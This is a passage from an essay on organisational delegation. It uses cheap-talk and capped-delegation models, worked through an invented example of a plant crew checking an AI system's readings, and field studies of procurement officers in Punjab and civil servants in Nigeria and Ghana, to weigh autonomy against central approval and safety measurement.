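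Urgency and overload also shift real authority to the field. In the model, headquarters investigates less when a decision is urgent, and a superior with many subordinates learns less about each one's work. A team that wants something headquarters would reject may therefore gain by asking late. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without a formal analysis, that a late proposal could be a warning sign and deserve closer attention.

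### What a biased report is worth

Headquarters could instead ask the team what it knows and then decide. An invented example shows how much this helps. The crew at a plant checks an AI system's readings by hand, and the right interval between checks depends on the condition of the sensors, which only the crew can see. Headquarters knows only that the right interval is between 0 and 1 day, and considers every value in that range equally likely. Because the checks are tedious, the crew always prefers an interval longer than the right one by an amount b. Headquarters' loss is the square of the difference between the chosen interval and the right one, so doubling the difference quadruples the loss.

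If headquarters decides blind, its best choice is half a day. Its average loss is

∫₀¹ (0.5 − x)² dx = 1/12 = 0.0833.

Now let b be 0.1 day, about two and a half hours, and let the crew send a report. If headquarters believed the reported figure, the crew would add 0.1 to the truth. Headquarters would expect this and subtract 0.1, which would give the crew a reason to add more. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender in this position in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Nearly four decades later, Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such reporting can be stable and replaced it, but the theorem itself was correct.)

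Here the crew can credibly report only whether the right interval is below or above 0.3. Headquarters responds with the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the right interval is exactly 0.3, the crew wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Below that point it prefers the lower response and above it the higher one, so it has no reason to lie. Within a range of width w the average loss is w²/12, which gives

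0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 = 0.0308.

The crew cannot make its report more precise by using three ranges, because it will report honestly only if each range is 4b wider than the one below it. With b = 0.1, three ranges would need more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 days, and only one day is available.

If the link drops 30 per cent of the reports at random, headquarters goes back to half a day whenever no report arrives, and its average loss rises to 0.7 × 0.0308 + 0.3 × 0.0833 = 0.0466.

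If the crew decides for itself, it chooses an interval 0.1 day too long every time, so the loss is 0.1² = 0.0100. That is about a third of the loss when headquarters decides from the crew's reports, even if every report arrives. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found more generally that headquarters does better to delegate than to ask for reports, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to headquarters' uncertainty. If headquarters already knew that the right interval lay between 0.4 and 0.6 day, it would do better to set the interval in advance than to delegate, because it could order half a day and lose only 0.2²/12 = 0.0033.

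### A limit fixed in advance

Headquarters can also let the crew decide within limits. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this arrangement in *On The Theory of Delegation*, where headquarters fixes a set of permitted decisions and the better-informed agent picks one. Mission command works in a similar way, as did the East India Company's licence for private trade.

Suppose headquarters caps the interval at 0.9 day. If the right interval is below 0.8, the crew still gets what it wants and the loss is 0.01. If the right interval is between 0.8 and 1, the crew settles for 0.9. The average loss is

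0.8 × 0.01 + ∫ from 0.8 to 1 of (0.9 − x)² dx = 0.0080 + 0.0007 = 0.0087.

The best cap is 0.9. When the crew chooses the longest permitted interval, headquarters can infer only that the right interval is between 0.8 and 1, and 0.9 is the middle of that range. For any b up to 0.5, the best cap is 1 − b.

The crew's preference matters much more if b is 0.3, about seven hours. Reports become worthless, because the upper range would have to be 1.2 days wider than the lower one. Full delegation loses 0.3² = 0.0900, slightly more than deciding blind. But a cap of 0.7 still helps. For right intervals up to 0.4 the crew overshoots by 0.3, and above that it chooses 0.7, so the loss is

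0.4 × 0.09 + ∫ from 0.4 to 1 of (0.7 − x)² dx = 0.0360 + 0.0180 = 0.0540.

| Who decides | Average loss, b = 0.1 | Average loss, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, blind | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Headquarters, on the crew's report | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| Headquarters, with 30 per cent of reports lost | 0.0466 | 0.0833 |
| The crew, without a limit | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| The crew, with a cap of 1 − b | 0.0087 | 0.0540 |

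The cap works during an outage because headquarters sends it beforehand, so the loss is 0.0087 regardless of how many later messages arrive. The crew can use everything it knows on the day, including details that headquarters would not have believed in a report. The cap overrides the crew only near the top of the scale. Headquarters knows that the right interval is never longer than a day, so a crew that wants 1.1 days must be following its own preference.

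Headquarters has to leave choices below the cap alone. If it saw the crew choose 0.8, it could work out that the right interval was 0.7 and would be tempted to correct it. A crew that expected the correction would choose a longer interval, and the problem of exaggerated reports would return. This danger is greater when the link works, because a broken link removes the temptation. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves headquarters worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

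Some decisions are hard but not impossible to reverse. For these, Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without approval and headquarters intervenes afterwards only if it finds that the loss is large. Unlike a cap, this arrangement needs a working communication link, and it doesn't help if the harm occurs before headquarters finds out.

Headquarters will have to guess b. If it sets the cap at 0.7 for a crew whose b is only 0.1, the loss is 0.0153, which is more than with no cap but half the loss when headquarters decides from reports. If it sets the cap at 0.9 for a crew whose b is 0.3, the loss is 0.0633, which is still less than if it decided without information or delegated without a cap. A log of the crew's choices can help correct the guess. Under a cap of 0.9, a crew would choose the highest value allowed 20 per cent of the time if its b were 0.1, and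 40 per cent of the time if its b were 0.3.

A limit can also discourage choices without forbidding them. Ambrus and Egorov (2009), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, find that the best arrangement can include headquarters attaching wasteful paperwork to some choices. For example, the plant's crew might be free to go beyond 0.9 day if the shift leader first wrote a two-page justification. The effort of writing it would lead crews to exceed the limit mainly when they had a strong reason, even if nobody at headquarters could read the justification until the link returned.

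### Catastrophes, mistakes at headquarters and learning

Squared error is a poor measure when harm begins suddenly at a threshold. Suppose the water becomes unsafe whenever the interval is too long by more than 0.08 day, about two hours. With b at 0.1, a crew without a limit always overshoots by 0.1, so the water becomes unsafe every time. Under the 0.9 cap, this happens 82 per cent of the time. If headquarters made the decision using the crew's reports, it would happen 34 per cent of the time, even though the average squared error would be more than three times as large as under either alternative.

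A crew that knew about the threshold would presumably be more careful, but it may not know, just as the island shift leader did not know about the warning in the queue. The only cap that rules out crossing the threshold is 0.08 day itself. Checking every two hours regardless of the sensors' condition gives an average squared error of 0.26, about three times the loss from deciding blind. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how bad unsafe water would be, and, as with the lease calculation, an average is a poor guide when the harm is catastrophic.

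The example also assumes that headquarters knows the possible range and has the right aim. If headquarters wrongly believed that no site ever needed checks more often than every six hours, it might set a minimum interval between checks that was dangerous at some sites. The mistake would then affect every site that obeyed, as the Forest Service's fire policy did.

The model also leaves out learning, because it covers a single decision. Real crews make the same decision many times, and a strict cap prevents them from finding out what happens beyond the cap. Headquarters could let one well-supervised site try intervals longer than the cap where a bad result would be easy to correct.

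### Teams that depend on one another

One crew's choice may affect other crews. Two island plants might share a technician who does the manual checks, so their schedules must be compatible. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models an organisation whose divisions must both adapt to local conditions and coordinate with one another. The division managers have private information and communicate strategically, as the crew does in the example.

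Alonso and colleagues found that, however important coordination is, letting division managers decide for themselves can work better than having headquarters decide, provided the managers are not too biased towards their own divisions and the divisions are not too different. A greater need to coordinate makes managers communicate better with each other but worse with headquarters.

That argument holds only if managers can talk to one another. The helicopter and fighter units over Iraq had no established way of sharing flight details, so leaving coordination to them could not have worked. Before headquarters lets two field teams settle a shared matter themselves, it should make sure they have a link that does not run through headquarters. Otherwise, an outage that cuts them off from headquarters will also cut them off from each other.

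Headquarters can also make one team's range of allowed choices depend on what another team reports. *Optimal Contingent Delegation* (Gan, Hu and Weng, 2022) studies two agents who each care only about their own conditions, while headquarters also wants their actions to match. It identifies when it is best to give each agent a range that shifts with the other's report. At the two plants, a report that one needed the technician every morning might narrow the other's range to the afternoon. If reports can go missing, each plant also needs a fixed range to fall back on, and headquarters should choose these two ranges so that the crews cannot both expect the technician at the same hour.

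### Procurement officers in Punjab

*The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on moving authority from the people who check decisions to the people who make them. It was run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and involved 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, who buy supplies for public offices and need monitors to approve their purchases. The experiment gave one group of officers more authority and their monitors less, offered a second group financial incentives for good performance, did both for a third, and left a fourth unchanged for comparison.

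Giving officers more authority alone reduced the prices they paid by 9 per cent without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Performance pay had little effect overall, but it helped officers whose monitors did not cause delays.

Requiring approval in Punjab therefore did the most harm where approval was slow, and rewards did little for officers who could not act on them in time. A field team waiting for an answer over a broken link is in a similar position. The comparison is imperfect because a Punjabi monitor could delay an approval deliberately, perhaps for his own benefit, while a satellite fault is accidental. Some of the gain from delegation in Punjab may have come from bypassing bad monitors, and a headquarters with honest reviewers and a poor link would not get that part.

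VoxDev's research summary *Autonomy* concludes that checking purchases in advance probably does more harm than good in many places, and suggests combining greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. This is sensible for stationery, because an auditor who finds an inflated price can recover the money or discipline the officer. The same rule would be dangerous for an AI system's access to chemical pumps, because an audit could come too late to undo the harm.

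### Civil servants in Nigeria and Ghana

Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, studied a much wider range of organisations, but without an experiment. They collected independent engineers' assessments of how far 4,700 Nigerian public projects had progressed. Most were construction projects such as roads and buildings, according to a summary by the IGC, a research centre on economic growth. They then surveyed management practices in the 63 civil service organisations responsible for the projects, measuring officials' autonomy and, separately, the use of incentives and monitoring.

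The 2013 working-paper version of *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* reports that completion rates were 18 per cent higher in organisations that scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy (roughly the gap between an average organisation and one that does better than five in six). They were 14 per cent lower in organisations that scored one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring. Thirty-eight per cent of the projects had never started, so there was much room for improvement.

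These are correlations, which the 2018 abstract calls associations. An organisation might monitor its officials closely because its projects were already failing, or trust them because it had recruited good people. The measure also combines incentives with monitoring, so we can't tell which of the two was associated with fewer completed projects. In *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, Rasul, Rogger and Williams later found the same pattern in 3,600 projects of the Ghanaian civil service. This makes a coincidence less likely, but their study has the same limitation.

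Aghion and Tirole's model offers one explanation. Construction projects often run into unforeseen problems, such as soft ground or a supplier who fails to deliver. An official who expects to be overruled, or blamed for departing from a target, has less reason to look for a solution. The same may be true of an engineer fitting an AI system into a client's old software, since much of that work also consists of dealing with unforeseen problems.

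### Why prices and finished projects are imperfect guides to safety

Everyone in the Punjab study could see what an officer had paid, and the researchers could compare that price with what others paid for similar goods. An unsafe permission may have no comparable figure, so autonomy could improve the results that managers measure while worsening others.

A good safety decision can even count as a failure when projects are judged by completion rate. If an engineer halts construction of a bridge because the foundations look weak, the project is recorded as unfinished. An AI developer that compared field teams by the number of systems they had launched would reward the teams least willing to halt a launch.

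Accidents are also too rare for an experiment of this size to measure. Suppose 600 officers each make 20 safety decisions a year, half the officers have extra autonomy, and autonomy doubles the risk of a serious accident from 1 in 10,000 decisions to 1 in 5,000. Over a year, the expected number of accidents is 0.6 in the comparison group and 1.2 in the autonomous group. The autonomous group would have no accidents about 30 per cent of the time (e^(−1.2)), and the researchers might then conclude that autonomy was harmless. A trial would need to count something more frequent, such as how often each team catches faults that the researchers planted.
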